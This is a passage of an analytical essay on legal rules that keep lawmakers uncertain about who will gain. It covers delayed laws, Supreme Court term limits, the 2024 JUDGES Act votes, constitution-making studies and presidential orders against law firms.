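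A ten-year delay cannot make the parties uncertain about whom a rule will favor if everyone expects the advantage to last for thirty. A much longer delay might, since the advantage can shift from one party to the other. Graber also recalls that after the Civil War, Democrats complained bitterly about the Senate because it gave so much power to the small, anti-slavery states of New England. But a delay long enough for the parties to change places again would raise Herz-Roiphe and Grewal's problem in its most serious form.

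### Splitting the benefits from the costs

Fagan and Levmore (2017), in *Legislative sunrises*, think a full sunrise, which delays both a law's costs and its benefits, can put legislators behind a veil of ignorance. For example, Congress might agree to create judgeships after the next presidential election. A partial sunrise that delays only the costs does the opposite if it lets today's legislators enjoy the benefits and leave the costs to others. Governments delay costs this way whenever they borrow to pay for something popular, which Fagan and Levmore call a recipe for inefficient legislation.

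Suppose a spending program pays the governing party's supporters 10 a year for 4 years. Everyone then pays taxes totaling 8 a year for 16 years to fund it, with the party's supporters paying half. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the payments are worth 31.7 today and the taxes cost 42.7, so the country as a whole loses about 11. The party's supporters receive 31.7 and pay only 21.4, so the party votes for the program.

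Suppose the payments are also delayed until year 5, when either party's supporters are equally likely to receive them. The party expects payments worth 10.8 and taxes of 21.4, so it votes no. Delaying both the payments and the taxes has stopped a bad law that delaying only the taxes would have encouraged.

Fagan and Levmore are generally sceptical of separating a policy's costs from its benefits in time, but they worry less when the costs come first, as they do with many climate policies. A legislature is unlikely to overburden people today for the sake of people in 2100, who cannot lobby it. A carbon tax is also an odd case for a veil, because coal companies know that they will pay it and the people who will gain most have no say in it.

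Fagan (2016), in *Political Paralysis and Timing Rules*, replied to Herz-Roiphe and Grewal by proposing that a law take effect after a specified event instead of on a set date. Legislators who disagree about the climate could pass a carbon tax that would start only if the average annual temperature rose 1.2 degrees above the pre-industrial level. Fagan calls this a stabilization rule. Those who fear warming expect the tax to start when it is needed, and those who doubt the science expect never to pay it.

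The two sides agree because each thinks its own view is right. A sceptic who sees a 10 per cent chance of reaching the trigger expects to lose only 5 from a tax that would cost her 50. She knows she would lose from the tax, so there is no veil effect, although the rule has the merit of making the outcome depend on the temperature rather than on who wins the argument. A trigger also has to be precise. Global temperatures averaged about 1.5 degrees above the pre-industrial level in 2024, so if Congress had passed such a law in 2016, the tax would probably be in force by now. Its opponents would have had strong reason to dispute which measurements counted and whether one hot year was enough.

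### Supreme Court term limits

Justices of the U.S. Supreme Court serve for life, and many Americans in both parties would prefer fixed terms. But starting them at any particular moment tends to help one party. In September 2020 three Democrats introduced a bill that would have given each president two appointments per four-year term, compared with a recent average of about 1.3. Joe Biden, then the favourite to win the presidency, would have been the first to benefit.

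In *Breaking the Stalemate on Supreme Court Term Limits with Delayed Implementation*, Conklin proposes that Congress pass term limits in 2021 and start them in 2029, because neither party could know in 2021 who would be president when they began. Conklin compares the delay to a coin toss, which two people who want to see different films may accept though neither would simply give way. The paper suggests the same method for executive power, the Senate's filibuster rules and election law.

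With a 2029 start date, no one in 2021 could know who would be making appointments by then, but Republican presidents had already appointed six of the nine justices. Several of the six could expect to serve well beyond 2029. If the limits had also applied to sitting justices, Republicans would have stood to lose a known advantage, whoever won the 2028 election. Exempting sitting justices would reduce this problem but make the reform even slower.

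Conklin acknowledges that politicians have little reason to spend time on a neutral law, because it does not favour their side. They might also have to explain why they would tolerate life tenure for another eight years if it is so harmful. Perhaps voters could push them to pass the law, but few voters care about term limits as much as they care about other issues.

People who don't have to run for re-election seem to find it easier to agree on structural reforms. In a National Constitution Center discussion, a participant in a project to draft new constitutional amendments said the drafters had been able to agree on such reforms because nobody knew which party would be in charge "in four years or in twelve years". The drafters also did not have to vote for the amendments in Congress or face a primary election afterwards.

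Delay also requires people to wait when they are least willing to. Jon Elster, in *Clearing and Strengthening the Channels of Constitution Making*, considers having a new constitution take effect only after some years, so that its framers would have to put themselves in everyone's place. He calls the idea "admittedly unrealistic", and notes elsewhere in the chapter that constitution-making is often urgent. Countries rarely replace their constitutions while things are going well, and after a revolution or a lost war, a ten-year delay would leave a country under the rules that had failed. Even the term-limits bill of 2020 was introduced eleven days after the death of Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, when Democrats were desperate to stop Republicans from filling her seat.

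Conklin answers that reform in eight or nine years is better than none, and that if Congress had passed such a reform nine years earlier, the country would already have term limits. This is a fair reply for a problem that has lasted for decades and will probably last for decades more, but it would not persuade people who think they are in an emergency.

### Repeal before the start

A delayed law gives its opponents years to repeal it, and by the end of the delay they know whom it will hurt. Conklin concedes that one party might revoke term limits just before they took effect. Congress cannot prevent this by statute, since one Congress generally cannot bind the next. A constitutional amendment would be much safer but much harder to pass.

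Delayed limits on those in power are especially vulnerable to repeal before they start, because the election that ends the uncertainty can give the power of repeal to the party the limit will hurt. Suppose a new limit on the president's powers will leave the governing party 4 units worse off and the opposition 6 units better off, and will start after an election that either party is equally likely to win. Each party expects a gain of 1 unit, so they agree to the limit. After the election, the winner knows that it will lose 4 units, and if it controls both Congress and the presidency, it can repeal the limit before it starts. The limit will survive only if the election divides power between the parties. If the chance of that is 40 per cent, each party's expected gain falls from 1 unit to 0.4.

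Walters (2025), in *Tomorrow's Climate Law, Today*, is more hopeful. He proposes that Congress enact strict limits on greenhouse gas emissions and steep penalties now, but delay their start for a long time. Climate policy usually fails because its costs come at once and its benefits come much later, and a delayed law would avoid the immediate costs. He accepts that Congress could undo the law, but argues that while the costs were still distant, legislators would have as little reason to repeal it as they had to oppose it. In the meantime companies would begin to prepare and the law would become harder to repeal.

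Whether companies prepare depends on whether they believe the law will survive, and either belief could prove self-fulfilling. If new equipment costs 30 per cent as much as being caught without it, a company should buy it only if it thinks the law has more than a 30 per cent chance of taking effect. Companies that have bought the equipment have less reason to lobby for repeal, and may even want the law to start so that their competitors have to pay as well. But if most companies wait, a large part of the industry will face penalties it cannot avoid, and legislators will probably give in.

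Recent climate law is discouraging. In 2022 Congress imposed a charge on oil and gas companies that leak too much methane, beginning with emissions in 2024. In July 2025 a new Congress postponed the charge until 2034. The same act cut many of the clean-energy subsidies Congress had approved in 2022, even though they had been paying out money and gaining supporters for three years.

The tax on expensive health plans in the Affordable Care Act of 2010 had a much longer delay. Employers' spending on health insurance is exempt from income tax, which encourages them to offer costly plans instead of higher wages. The new tax was to take 40 per cent of a plan's value above $10,200 a year for one person or $27,500 for a family. The Senate's bill would have started it in 2013. Trade unions, many of whose members had generous plans, objected and won a promise in January 2010 that union-negotiated plans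 would be exempt until 2018. The final law delayed the tax until 2018 for everyone.

Obama would have left office by 2018, when the tax was due to start, but unions and employers with expensive plans had known since 2009 that they would pay. The delay made it possible to enact the tax without hiding anyone's stake. The reform as a whole was also a partial sunrise of the kind that Fagan and Levmore warn against, because its main insurance subsidies began in 2014, four years before the tax that was supposed to help pay for them.

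Some employers trimmed their plans in anticipation, as Walters's argument would predict, but most of the pressure was on Congress to delay or repeal the tax. In December 2015 Congress postponed it to 2020, and in January 2018 to 2022. In July 2019 the House voted 419 to 6 to repeal it, and Congress did so that December in a spending package, giving up nearly $200 billion in expected revenue over ten years. The government never collected any of the tax. Each time, Congress acted about two years or more before the start date, so the delay protected the tax for less time than its length suggested. Legislators have since also postponed some duties on AI developers before those duties took effect.

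Other delayed burdens have survived. In 1983 Congress raised the age for a full Social Security pension from 65 to 67. The change affected only people who were then 45 or younger, the oldest of whom turned 62 in 2000. The age rose in two-month steps, reaching 67 for people born in 1960 or later. Congress has never reversed the change, although the people it affected had seventeen years to organize before any of them could claim a smaller pension.

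Anyone could tell from a birth date who would lose from the pension change, so the losers were no harder to identify than the owners of expensive health plans. But there were tens of millions of them, each facing a modest loss far in the future, and no union or industry stood to lose much more than the rest. The change also started gradually, so there was no single day on which a large group would suddenly be worse off. Repeal would have reopened the gap in the pension fund that the change had helped to close, so a legislator who wanted to undo it had to find the money elsewhere.

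## Evidence from judgeship bills and constitution-making

Legislators rarely vote on the same rule both before and after they learn who will gain from it. Congress came close to doing this in 2024 with a bill to create 66 federal trial judgeships. The Senate passed it three months before the presidential election, and the House passed the same text five weeks after it.

### How Congress usually adds judges

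The president nominates federal judges, the Senate confirms them, and they serve for life. A law that creates judgeships therefore gives a lasting benefit to the party that holds the presidency when the seats open. Heavy caseloads often create the need for more judges, but *Congressional Control of the Courts* (de Figueiredo and Tiller, 1996) showed that the timing has often depended on whether the same party controlled Congress and the presidency. It also found that both caseloads and party control affected the number of new seats. Adding judges when one party controls both branches shifts the political balance of the courts towards that party sooner.

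One would expect this of self-interested legislators who know who will make the appointments. But parties can sometimes agree on new judges without a veil. In 1990 a Democratic Congress created 85 judgeships for a Republican president, George H. W. Bush, to fill. The Washington Examiner's *Judiciary leaders ask Congress to create new judgeships after Biden vetoed bill* describes this as a bipartisan effort. Congress has not passed a comprehensive expansion since.

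In 2021, when Joe Biden was president, House Democrat Hank Johnson proposed 203 new judgeships, which Biden could have started filling as soon as the bill became law. The same year, Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed judgeships that would open in 2025 and 2029. Josh Blackman, a law professor, told The Washington Times (2021) that he liked the senators' approach because nobody knew who would be president by then.

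### The JUDGES Act of 2024

Young and Coons tried again in April 2024 with the JUDGES Act, which had five sponsors from each party. It followed the advice of the Judicial Conference, the judiciary's policymaking body, which had asked for 66 more trial judgeships to handle rising caseloads.

The original bill would have opened 35 of the seats in January 2025 and 31 in 2029, so the winner of the 2024 election would have filled more than half. The Senate Judiciary Committee replaced this plan with six smaller batches over ten years (U.S. Senate, *Judicial Understaffing Delays Getting Emergencies Solved Act of 2024*, 2024). The next president would fill 25 seats, and the other 41 would open over the following two presidential terms. If each election were a coin toss, a party would have had a one in four chance of filling no seats under the original plan and a one in eight chance under the new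 one.

The committee approved the new version unanimously (Office of Senator Todd Young, 2024), and the Senate passed it by unanimous consent on 1 August. Republicans controlled the House and did not hold a vote before the election on 5 November. Donald Trump won, and on 12 December the House passed the bill by 236 votes to 173, with 207 Republicans and 29 Democrats in favor and 171 Democrats and 2 Republicans against (Congressional Record, 2024). Biden vetoed the bill on 23 December. The House majority was well short of the two thirds needed to override the veto.

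Johnson and another Democrat, Jerrold Nadler, had introduced the House version with Darrell Issa, a California Republican, but spoke against it in December. Nadler explained that neither party had wanted to give the other's president new judges, so the bill had both sides take a chance on the election. Nobody could tell the future, he said, so "we were all at an equal disadvantage". Nadler and Johnson opposed the bill once they knew the result, like the losing party in the earlier two-party example.

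Most Democrats voted no, although their party had fairly little to lose. Issa pointed out that 25 seats were a small part of a bench of 890, and that Trump could expect to fill about 100 vacancies anyway. Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, said that about half of the first 25 seats were in states with two Democratic senators, and by custom senators can block nominees to trial courts in their own states. Of the 29 Democrats who voted yes, 11 came from California, which would have received more than 20 new judges, so the benefit to their state may have outweighed the loss to their party.

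### What else changed between August and December

In his *Message to the Senate on the President's Veto of S. 4199* (2024), Biden gave other reasons for his veto and did not mention the election. He wrote that the House had acted hastily and had not resolved how to allocate the seats, and that Congress had not fully explored how much of the work senior judges (who are semi-retired) and magistrate judges could do. He also objected that some seats would go to states whose senators had tried to keep existing vacancies open, which suggested to him that caseloads were not the real motive for the bill.

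Judge Robert Conrad, who directs the courts' administrative office, replied that the analysis behind the bill had taken senior and magistrate judges into account, according to The Hill's *Biden takes heat for vetoing bill that would add new judgeships*. The allocation of seats was also the one that no Democratic senator had opposed in August. Biden may always have had these doubts, but they don't explain why so many other Democrats changed their minds. In Bloomberg Government's *White House Threatens to Veto Bill Adding US Trial Judges* (2024), Coons called the veto threat "understandable" given the politics and said he did not disagree with the president.

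At about the same time, Biden signed a law that made ten temporary judgeships permanent (U.S. Courts, *The Courts and Congress*, 2025). He was therefore willing to approve some judgeships after the election, but this law preserved existing seats rather than giving Trump new ones to fill.

The Senate's unanimity is weaker evidence than it looks. A bill passes by unanimous consent if nobody objects, so no senator has to record a vote or even think hard about the bill. A mildly opposed senator might have let it through to avoid annoying colleagues and the judges in her state. A single determined opponent could have stopped it, though, so its passage shows that nobody minded enough to object. The House vote shows how many members supported the bill when they had to choose. Comparing the two therefore exaggerates how much opinion changed. A recorded House vote in September would have been a much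 better comparison.

Some Democrats objected to Trump in particular. Nadler said that Trump treated the courts as an extension of his political operation, and Johnson listed people whom Trump had just picked for high office. But Trump was already the Republican nominee in August, so Democratic senators had accepted a substantial risk that he would fill the first 25 seats. Most House Democrats opposed the bill once it was certain that he would.

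Democrats may also have voted no out of anger, since they believed Republicans had broken a promise to pass the bill before the election. People often reject an offer they consider unfair even when accepting it would leave them better off. But Nadler said he would gladly support the bill after Trump's inauguration if the new seats went to presidents whom nobody could yet name. This suggests that he cared about which president would fill the seats as well as the promise.

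The votes are better evidence that uncertainty helps parties agree than that it makes them impartial. The Judicial Conference had already worked out how many judges each district needed, so the parties only had to accept its list. Johnson's 2021 bill may be an example of what a party might write if it knew who would make the appointments. It would have created about three times as many seats as the Conference recommended in 2023, all available while his party held the presidency, although he may have meant it as a starting point for negotiation.

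### Waiting for the result

House leaders said they had been too busy to take up the JUDGES Act before the election. Jordan told a committee that they "just didn't get to the legislation". Other Republicans pointed to negotiations over federal spending, according to Courthouse News' *Republicans breathe new life into judgeships bill, but Democrats remain skeptical* (2025).

Fix the Court, a group that campaigns for court reform, gives this account some support. It says the House met on only 13 days between the Senate's action and the election, while the Senate had taken 19 working days to bring the bill from committee to the floor. It also says many Democrats had wanted to attach the bill to the annual defence act, which was expected to pass after the election. If so, at least some Democrats did not regard election day as a firm deadline.

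But the bill didn't need much time. Nadler said the House could have passed it in September under its fast procedure for uncontroversial bills, and when the leaders brought it up, they allowed one hour of debate. Issa told the House he wished they had acted sooner, and that Biden would have been more likely to sign the bill when he thought his vice president would succeed him. Nadler said Issa had joined him in begging the leaders to hold a vote. A crowded calendar may have contributed to the delay, but it's hard to believe it was the whole reason.

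Whatever the leaders intended, a party that controls the timing of a vote has good reason to wait. Suppose that new judges are worth 5 to each party because they make the courts faster. The party whose president fills the first batch gains another 25, and the other party loses 25. Later batches are equally likely to favour either party, so they add nothing on average. Before an election with even odds, each party expects a gain of 5, so both are willing to pass the bill.

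Now suppose that one party can delay the vote until after the election. If it loses, it drops the bill and gets 0. If it wins, it brings up the bill and gains 30, unless the other party manages to block it. If the probability of a block is *v*, waiting is worth

½ × 30 × (1 − *v*) = 15(1 − *v*).

This is more than 5 whenever *v* is less than two thirds. A party can therefore gain by waiting even if the other party will probably block the bill. The other party expects a loss of 10(1 − *v*), because the bill reaches it only after it has lost the election. Jamie Raskin, a Democrat, made the same complaint at a hearing in 2025, accusing Republicans of believing only in "heads I win, tails you lose".

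A party that is free to wait for the result can therefore defeat the device, however carefully the drafters have divided the benefits. In 2024 Biden could still block the bill with a veto, so neither the Republicans nor the courts gained anything from the delay.

The drafters could have made waiting less attractive by opening the first seats after the first presidential election to follow the bill's enactment. Their text instead set the date at 21 January 2025, whether Congress passed the bill in September or December. Under the alternative, a vote in December 2024 would have moved the first batch to 2029. The House leaders could still have delayed, but they would not have known which president would fill the seats.

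### The dispute over a start date

Issa introduced a new version of the bill, H.R. 1702, in February 2025. The House Judiciary Committee approved it in March by 16 votes to 11, and Lou Correa of California was the only Democrat in favour, according to the ABA Journal's *Bill to create 66 new federal judgeships advances*. Trump would have filled the first batch of judgeships. Issa argued that both parties would still appoint judges over the decade unless one of them held the Senate and the White House throughout.

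The day after the committee vote, Johnson, Nadler and Raskin introduced a rival bill, H.R. 1929. Congress Docket's *JUDGES Act of 2025* (2025) summarizes it as creating 63 permanent judgeships in 14 states over ten years, beginning in 2029. Congress Docket's summary of Issa's bill gives the same number of permanent seats, states and years, but a 2025 start. Democrats were offering Republicans much the same bargain as in 2024, in which the first seats would be filled by the winner of a presidential election that nobody could yet predict, this time the one in 2028.

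| Bill | President at the time | Who proposed it | When the first seats would open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson's 2021 bill | Biden | House Democrats | At once |
| Young and Coons's 2021 bill | Biden | Senators from both parties | 2025 |
| JUDGES Act of 2024 | Biden | Senators from both parties | 2025 |
| H.R. 1702 | Trump | Mainly House Republicans | 2025 |
| H.R. 1929 | Trump | House Democrats | 2029 |

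Bills written by the president's own party opened the new judgeships during that president's term, while bills written by both parties or by the president's opponents opened them after the next presidential election. Johnson, for example, wanted the seats opened immediately under Biden but not until 2029 under Trump.

In July 2025, talks on a bipartisan Senate bill were on hold because the parties disagreed about when to authorize the new seats, according to the Federal Bar Association, a lawyers' group that lobbies for more judges. The talks resumed early in 2026. By April, House leaders were waiting to see what the Senate produced before voting on Issa's bill, according to the association's *Government Relations Update* (2026). In May, Young was working on a revised version, but it was unclear whether any Democrats would support it. In July, the association had no developments to report,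 and neither House bill had reached a floor vote by late 2026.

Republicans controlled both houses of Congress and the presidency throughout this period, so the pattern that de Figueiredo and Tiller found would suggest new judgeships. But one party's control of the government does not guarantee an expansion, because 41 senators can block most bills, and Democrats had more than 41.

Democrats won control of the Senate in the November 2026 midterms, and Trump may struggle to get any more judges confirmed after they take over in January 2027, according to *Trump judges most likely to be confirmed before new Senate takes over* (Skinner 2026). Issa had argued in 2024 that Republicans could count on the Senate for only two years. If Biden had signed the JUDGES Act, 14 of the first 25 seats would have opened under a Republican Senate and the other 11 in 2027 under a Democratic one, so Democrats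 would probably have lost less than they feared.

The same result could make a new agreement easier to reach. Judgeships that open in 2027 are worth less to Republicans if a Democratic Senate can refuse to fill them, so Republicans would give up less by accepting a 2029 start. Neither party will know until November 2028 who will fill those seats. But a party that feels sure of winning in 2028 may still prefer to wait and ask for more.

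### Studies of constitution-makers

The theory was originally about people choosing a constitution, and researchers have studied how such people actually behave. Nobody has been able to watch the same delegates vote both with and without knowing their stake, so researchers have to look for the veil effect indirectly.

Robert McGuire and Robert Ohsfeldt tested statistically whether delegates' economic interests helped predict their votes at the Constitutional Convention of 1787 and the state ratifying conventions. This is difficult to do for the Convention, which recorded votes by state, so historians have had to infer how individual delegates voted. McGuire and Ohsfeldt found some support for the view that economic self-interest influenced the delegates, according to Ginsburg and Dixon's *Deciding not to decide* (2011).

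If the delegates had known nothing about their own stakes, their property should not have predicted their votes. The finding therefore counts against the idea that a thick veil covered the whole Convention, but a veil may still have covered parts of the constitution. A delegate might have known exactly what a clause on debts would do to his investments without knowing whom the method of choosing a president would favour.

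A better test would compare support for different clauses. Suppose that 80 per cent of delegates who owned government bonds supported a clause on repaying the national debt, compared with 50 per cent of those who owned none. Suppose also that 60 per cent of both groups supported a clause on how long senators should serve. This pattern would fit the veil argument, since bondholders could foresee how the debt clause would affect them but not how the Senate clause would. But it would also appear if bondholders had no stake in how long senators served. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need to know what the delegates expected as well as what they owned.

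Jon Elster's *Arguing and Bargaining in Two Constituent Assemblies* (2000) compares the debates of the American Convention, which met in secret, with those of the French assembly of 1789 to 1791, which met in public. Delegates who argue try to persuade one another with reasons, while delegates who bargain use threats and promises. Ginsburg and Dixon report that Elster has suggested that public assemblies encourage arguing and secret ones encourage bargaining.

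If he is right, an audience can make selfish people sound impartial even when they know exactly what they stand to gain. A deputy who wants a seat in the next legislature would be embarrassed to say so in front of a crowd, so he has to talk about the public good and may end up voting for it. That embarrassment may partly explain why Robespierre's colleagues voted almost unanimously to bar themselves from the next legislature.

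George Mason's appeal to the delegates' descendants is harder to explain this way, because he made it behind closed doors. But he still had to persuade other delegates, and a speech can show which arguments a politician thought would work without showing what decided anyone's vote. Comparing the two assemblies also cannot isolate the effect of secrecy, because the French assembly was many times larger than the American one and met during a revolution.

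Some later constitution-makers have used rules like Robespierre's. Ginsburg and Dixon cite a Thai provision that barred members of a constitution-drafting assembly from running for parliament for two years after they left. Like the French decree, the ban took away an immediate benefit instead of making it uncertain. Drafters who hoped to run later still had a stake in how powerful parliament would be, though they could be less sure of winning a seat.

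Constitution-makers can also leave a difficult question to someone else. Ginsburg and Dixon checked whether 981 national constitutions explicitly left any of 120 issues to ordinary legislation. They found that 579 (59 per cent) left at least one, and that those 579 left nearly four on average. The average rose from 1.56 issues for constitutions that took effect before 1919 to 3.50 for those that took effect after the Second World War.

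Postponing a decision makes it easier to agree on the rest of a constitution, but the legislators who later make that decision may know exactly who will gain. Drafters would have less need to postpone decisions if uncertainty at the founding were enough to settle every dispute. But the numbers don't show why drafters postponed any particular issue. The drafters may have lacked time or information, or thought that later legislators would make a better decision.

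Country studies can follow particular parties more closely than a count of clauses can. *Behind a Veil of Ignorance?* (2015), edited by Louis Imbeau and Steve Jacob, collects such studies on power and uncertainty in constitutional design. One test of the theory is whether parties that were unsure of winning power wrote stricter limits on that power.

But a party may also want strict limits because it is fairly sure that it will lose. A party with an even chance of losing the next election expected a gain of 1 from the earlier limit on the president's powers. A party with a 90 per cent chance of losing would expect a gain of 5, so it would favour the limit more strongly despite being less uncertain about its future. It would support the limit out of ordinary self-interest, but a study that simply compared weak parties with strong ones could mistake that support for a veil effect.

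Researchers therefore need evidence of what a party expected when it made its choice, such as private letters or opinion polls from the time. The later election result is a poor substitute because a party can misjudge its prospects, as Saakashvili's may have done in Georgia.

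## What is lost when rule-makers cannot see who gains

An orchestra loses very little by holding auditions behind a screen. The judges can't see whether a player is a friend or a former pupil, but they can still hear how well she plays. It is harder to build such a screen for legislators. Suppose they are deciding which rivers need flood walls. A flood map shows where walls would save the most houses, but it also shows each legislator whether her own district will get one. Withholding the map would remove their selfish reasons for choosing one river over another, but it would also remove the information they need to choose well.

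Vermeule describes this as a trade-off between information and neutrality. His example draws on Saul Levmore's work on conflicts of interest. A regulator who used to work in an industry understands it better than a generalist does but, unlike the generalist, has friends there to protect.

Suppose the expert makes the right decision 90 per cent of the time when her friends have no stake in it. When they do have one, she sides with them and is right only half the time. The generalist is right 70 per cent of the time, whoever has a stake. If the expert's friends have a stake in a share *s* of the cases, her success rate is

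0.9(1 − *s*) + 0.5*s* = 0.9 − 0.4*s*,

which is better than the generalist's as long as *s* is below one half. At exactly one half they tie at 70 per cent. An agency could then do better by giving the generalist only the cases that affect the expert's friends, which would raise the success rate to 80 per cent. A rule that makes officials step aside from particular cases therefore wastes less knowledge than a rule against hiring experts, but somebody has to find out who the expert's friends are.

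A rule that delayed every law by ten years would waste far more. Vermeule thinks it might have an enormous veil effect and still be a disaster, because legislators who knew nothing of the past decade would have written all the laws in force. Congress's response to the 2020 pandemic would take effect in 2030. The harm from a delay depends on how fast the subject changes. Delaying a change in congressional pay until after an election loses little useful knowledge, but a threshold for AI models may be out of date within a few years.

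### Less reason to act at all

Uncertainty about who will gain from a bill can also leave nobody willing to write it. Suppose a bill would make each of 100 districts 1 unit better off, and would also take 5 units from each of 50 districts and give 5 to each of the other 50. Getting it passed would take its sponsor 3 units of effort. If she knows that her district is among the winners, the bill is worth 1 + 5 − 3 = 3 to her, so she pursues it. If her district is equally likely to gain or lose the 5 units, the expected transfer is zero and the bill is worth 1 − 3 = −2 to her. She drops it, although it would have brought the country 100 units for 3 units of effort.

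This uncertainty also stops bad bills. If the bill instead made every district 1 unit worse off, a sponsor who knew she would win the transfer would still gain 1 unit and push ahead. Behind the veil, she would expect to lose 4 units. Whether the veil leaves the country better off depends on how many of the bills driven by self-interest are worth having.

The drafters of the American Constitution discussed this as a question of "energy". On Vermeule's reading, they thought self-interest was people's main motive for acting, and that impartial reason was a better motive but a much weaker one. If officials had some control over how much they did, a veil rule that removed the hope of private gain would therefore lead to fairer decisions but fewer of them.

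James Madison thought that state legislatures were doing too much. He defended the bans on retroactive crimes, bills of attainder and interference with contracts by saying that Americans were weary of "fluctuating policy". He wrote that each interference led to another and that speculators with influence profited from the changes. Part of his complaint would apply even if every new law were good, because merchants can adapt to almost any debt law unless it changes every year.

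Alexander Hamilton called energy in the executive "a leading character in the definition of good government", and wanted the president to have a personal interest in the office and its powers. A president who alone got the credit for a useful project would have a reason to start it, and one attached to his powers would defend them against Congress.

### Why Congress is under more veil rules than the president

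The Constitution forbids Congress from punishing people by name or for conduct that was legal at the time. It also makes members wait before they can collect a pay rise or take an office they have created. But it places almost no such limits on the powers that the president and the courts exercise on their own.

Vermeule argues that nothing in the nature of those powers requires this. A president can pardon a friend for a past crime, but the Constitution could have let him forgive only classes of offence, and only in advance, much as English kings long claimed a power to waive laws. Prosecutors can choose whom to charge after particular people have broken a law, but they could be bound by guidelines written beforehand. Judges could answer legal questions before a dispute arises, without knowing who would win as a result, as courts in several American states and some other countries do.

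He acknowledges that his way of counting may exaggerate the contrast. For example, he treats the rule that a president's salary cannot change during the president's term as a limit on Congress, because Congress sets the salary by law.

His explanation is that the drafters feared too much activity from Congress and too little from the president. Veil rules discourage activity, so it made sense to impose them on Congress but not on the president, even if more of the president's actions would then be selfish.

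Other writers suggest that veil rules are unnecessary where something else keeps decision-makers impartial. Federal judges serve for life, follow precedent and may not discuss a case privately with one side, so they need a veil less. Vermeule finds this plausible for judges but not for presidents, who have none of these protections and face much the same interest-group pressure as legislators. The argument that presidents only carry out laws Congress made behind a veil does not cover pardons, which they can grant without any statute.

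Someone might answer that a president acts alone and so bears all the disgrace of a selfish decision. Madison argued that members of any group each bear only a share of the blame. But he also thought that large districts, long Senate terms and two chambers would restrain Congress. If such safeguards are enough, it is unclear why Congress needs veil rules.

Another possible explanation, based on the trade-off between information and neutrality, is that veil rules do less damage in Congress because legislators can manage with less information. Vermeule accepts that this trade-off helps to explain why constitutions don't use veil rules everywhere, but he objects that it could explain any pattern. If the president were under strict veil rules and Congress under none, one could just as easily say that Congress could not do without the information.

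Vermeule's own explanation is open to a version of this objection, since one can justify almost any pattern by deciding how active each branch ought to be. In its favor, Madison and Hamilton wrote down how active they wanted Congress and the president to be. The explanation is weaker for the courts, because judges mostly wait for others to bring them cases. Vermeule concedes that his assumptions fit the early judiciary less well, but replies that the drafters had English judges in mind and did not clearly separate judging from executive power.

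### Presidential orders against named law firms

This argument explains a choice made in 1787. Presidents now make a good deal of law using broad powers that Congress has delegated. Vermeule concedes that, for anyone designing a constitution today, the existing pattern might be "skewed in precisely the wrong direction". He adds that ordinary legislation has already corrected some of this. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, forbids them to treat similar cases differently without good reason, and courts are reluctant to let agencies make retroactive rules. But the act does not cover orders that a president issues personally.

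On 6 March 2025 President Donald Trump signed an order called "Addressing Risks from Perkins Coie LLP". Perkins Coie, a large law firm, had represented Hillary Clinton's campaign against him in 2016, and in 2020 its clients had defeated all but one of his campaign's challenges to the election results. Within weeks he signed orders against WilmerHale, Jenner & Block and Susman Godfrey, and all four firms later sued. According to the Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*, the orders sought to suspend the security clearances of the firms' lawyers, restrict their access to federal buildings and officials, and make government contractors disclose whether they had hired the firms. The disclosure requirement threatened a lot of Perkins Coie's business, because its fifteen largest clients, which provided almost a quarter of its revenue, all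 held federal contracts or subcontracts.

Trump knew whom his orders against law firms would hurt. In its WilmerHale ruling, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) quoted him as saying after his election victory that there were "a lot of law firms that we're going to be going after". The judge in *Jenner & Block LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2025) found that the order against Jenner had targeted the firm for its causes, its clients and a lawyer it once employed.

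All four firms won. In *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Judge Beryl Howell (2025) held that the order violated the First Amendment by punishing the firm for its views and its choice of clients. She also found that the order denied the firm due process and equal protection, interfered with its clients' right to a lawyer, and was unconstitutionally vague. By June 2025, when the same court decided *Susman Godfrey LLP v. Executive Office of the President* (2025), every judge who had considered one of these orders had blocked it permanently and in full.

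Howell did not list the ban on bills of attainder among her grounds. Perkins Coie (2025) had argued that the order was "akin to a bill of attainder", but when she raised the question in court, the government's lawyer replied that the ban applies only to Congress. A response in the legal journal Just Security called this a dangerous formalism that ignores the separation of powers. The government's reading matches what Vermeule wrote in 2001, that no similar check applied to a president acting on his own authority.

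The government appealed, told the D.C. Circuit on 2 March 2026 that it would drop the appeals, and changed its mind the next day. Former senior officials then argued, in a brief published by the Society for the Rule of Law (2026), that the orders do break the attainder ban. Three judges heard the case on 14 May. According to Law360's *Perkins Coie LLP v. DOJ, et al*, the government's lawyer told them that courts cannot review a president's decision to revoke a security clearance, whatever the reason, even if the holder had refused to pay a $1 million bribe. The court does not seem to have ruled by early December 2026, so the rulings in favour of the four firms still stand.

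These orders partly support the concession. The president could name a target that Congress would have had to describe in general terms, but the firms could still rely on the First Amendment. The openly stated motives in the orders helped them. If a president named a firm and gave a bland reason, its lawyers might struggle to prove retaliation. If an attainder ban covered such orders, they could also argue that the order was by its nature a punishment.

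Either way, a firm has to be willing to sue. Best Law Firms' *Trump Administration Hopes to Revive Executive Orders Targeting Law Firms* reports that nine other firms made deals with Trump instead, together offering nearly $1 billion in free legal work. Howell observed that the published terms seemed only to postpone the threat of an order.

A general ban on presidential decisions about particular people would be absurd, since nobody can judge whether a person is fit to see secrets without knowing who she is. But the order against Perkins Coie made little use of such knowledge. About 24 of the firm's employees held clearances, two of them as military reservists. None of them had helped hire Fusion GPS, the research company at the centre of Trump's complaint about the 2016 campaign, and the lawyers who did had left the firm at least three years before the order. A rule against sanctioning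 a whole firm by name would still have let officials examine each of the 24, so they would have lost very little information.

### Why constitutions rarely use lotteries

When the first Senate met in 1789, a third of its members were to serve two years, a third four years, and a third six. The senators divided themselves into three groups, and one member of each drew a slip of paper to decide that group's term. Nobody could gain by arranging the groups unfairly, because nobody knew which group would get six years.

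A lottery is the most direct way to create uncertainty, since it doesn't depend on elections being close or the future being hard to predict. American law chooses potential jurors and assigns judges to appeals panels by lot. Vermeule notes that people rarely defend these practices as veil rules, but the practices make bribery and manipulation harder in much the same way. A litigant cannot bribe a juror in advance if nobody knows who will serve.

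Constitutions could go much further. Vermeule imagines a lottery that assigns legislators to districts at election time, so that they would have less reason to do favours for any one place. The law professor John McGinnis proposed drawing Supreme Court panels at random from the lower courts. Judges would vote on whether to hear a case without knowing who would decide it, so they could not pick cases to suit a friendly majority.

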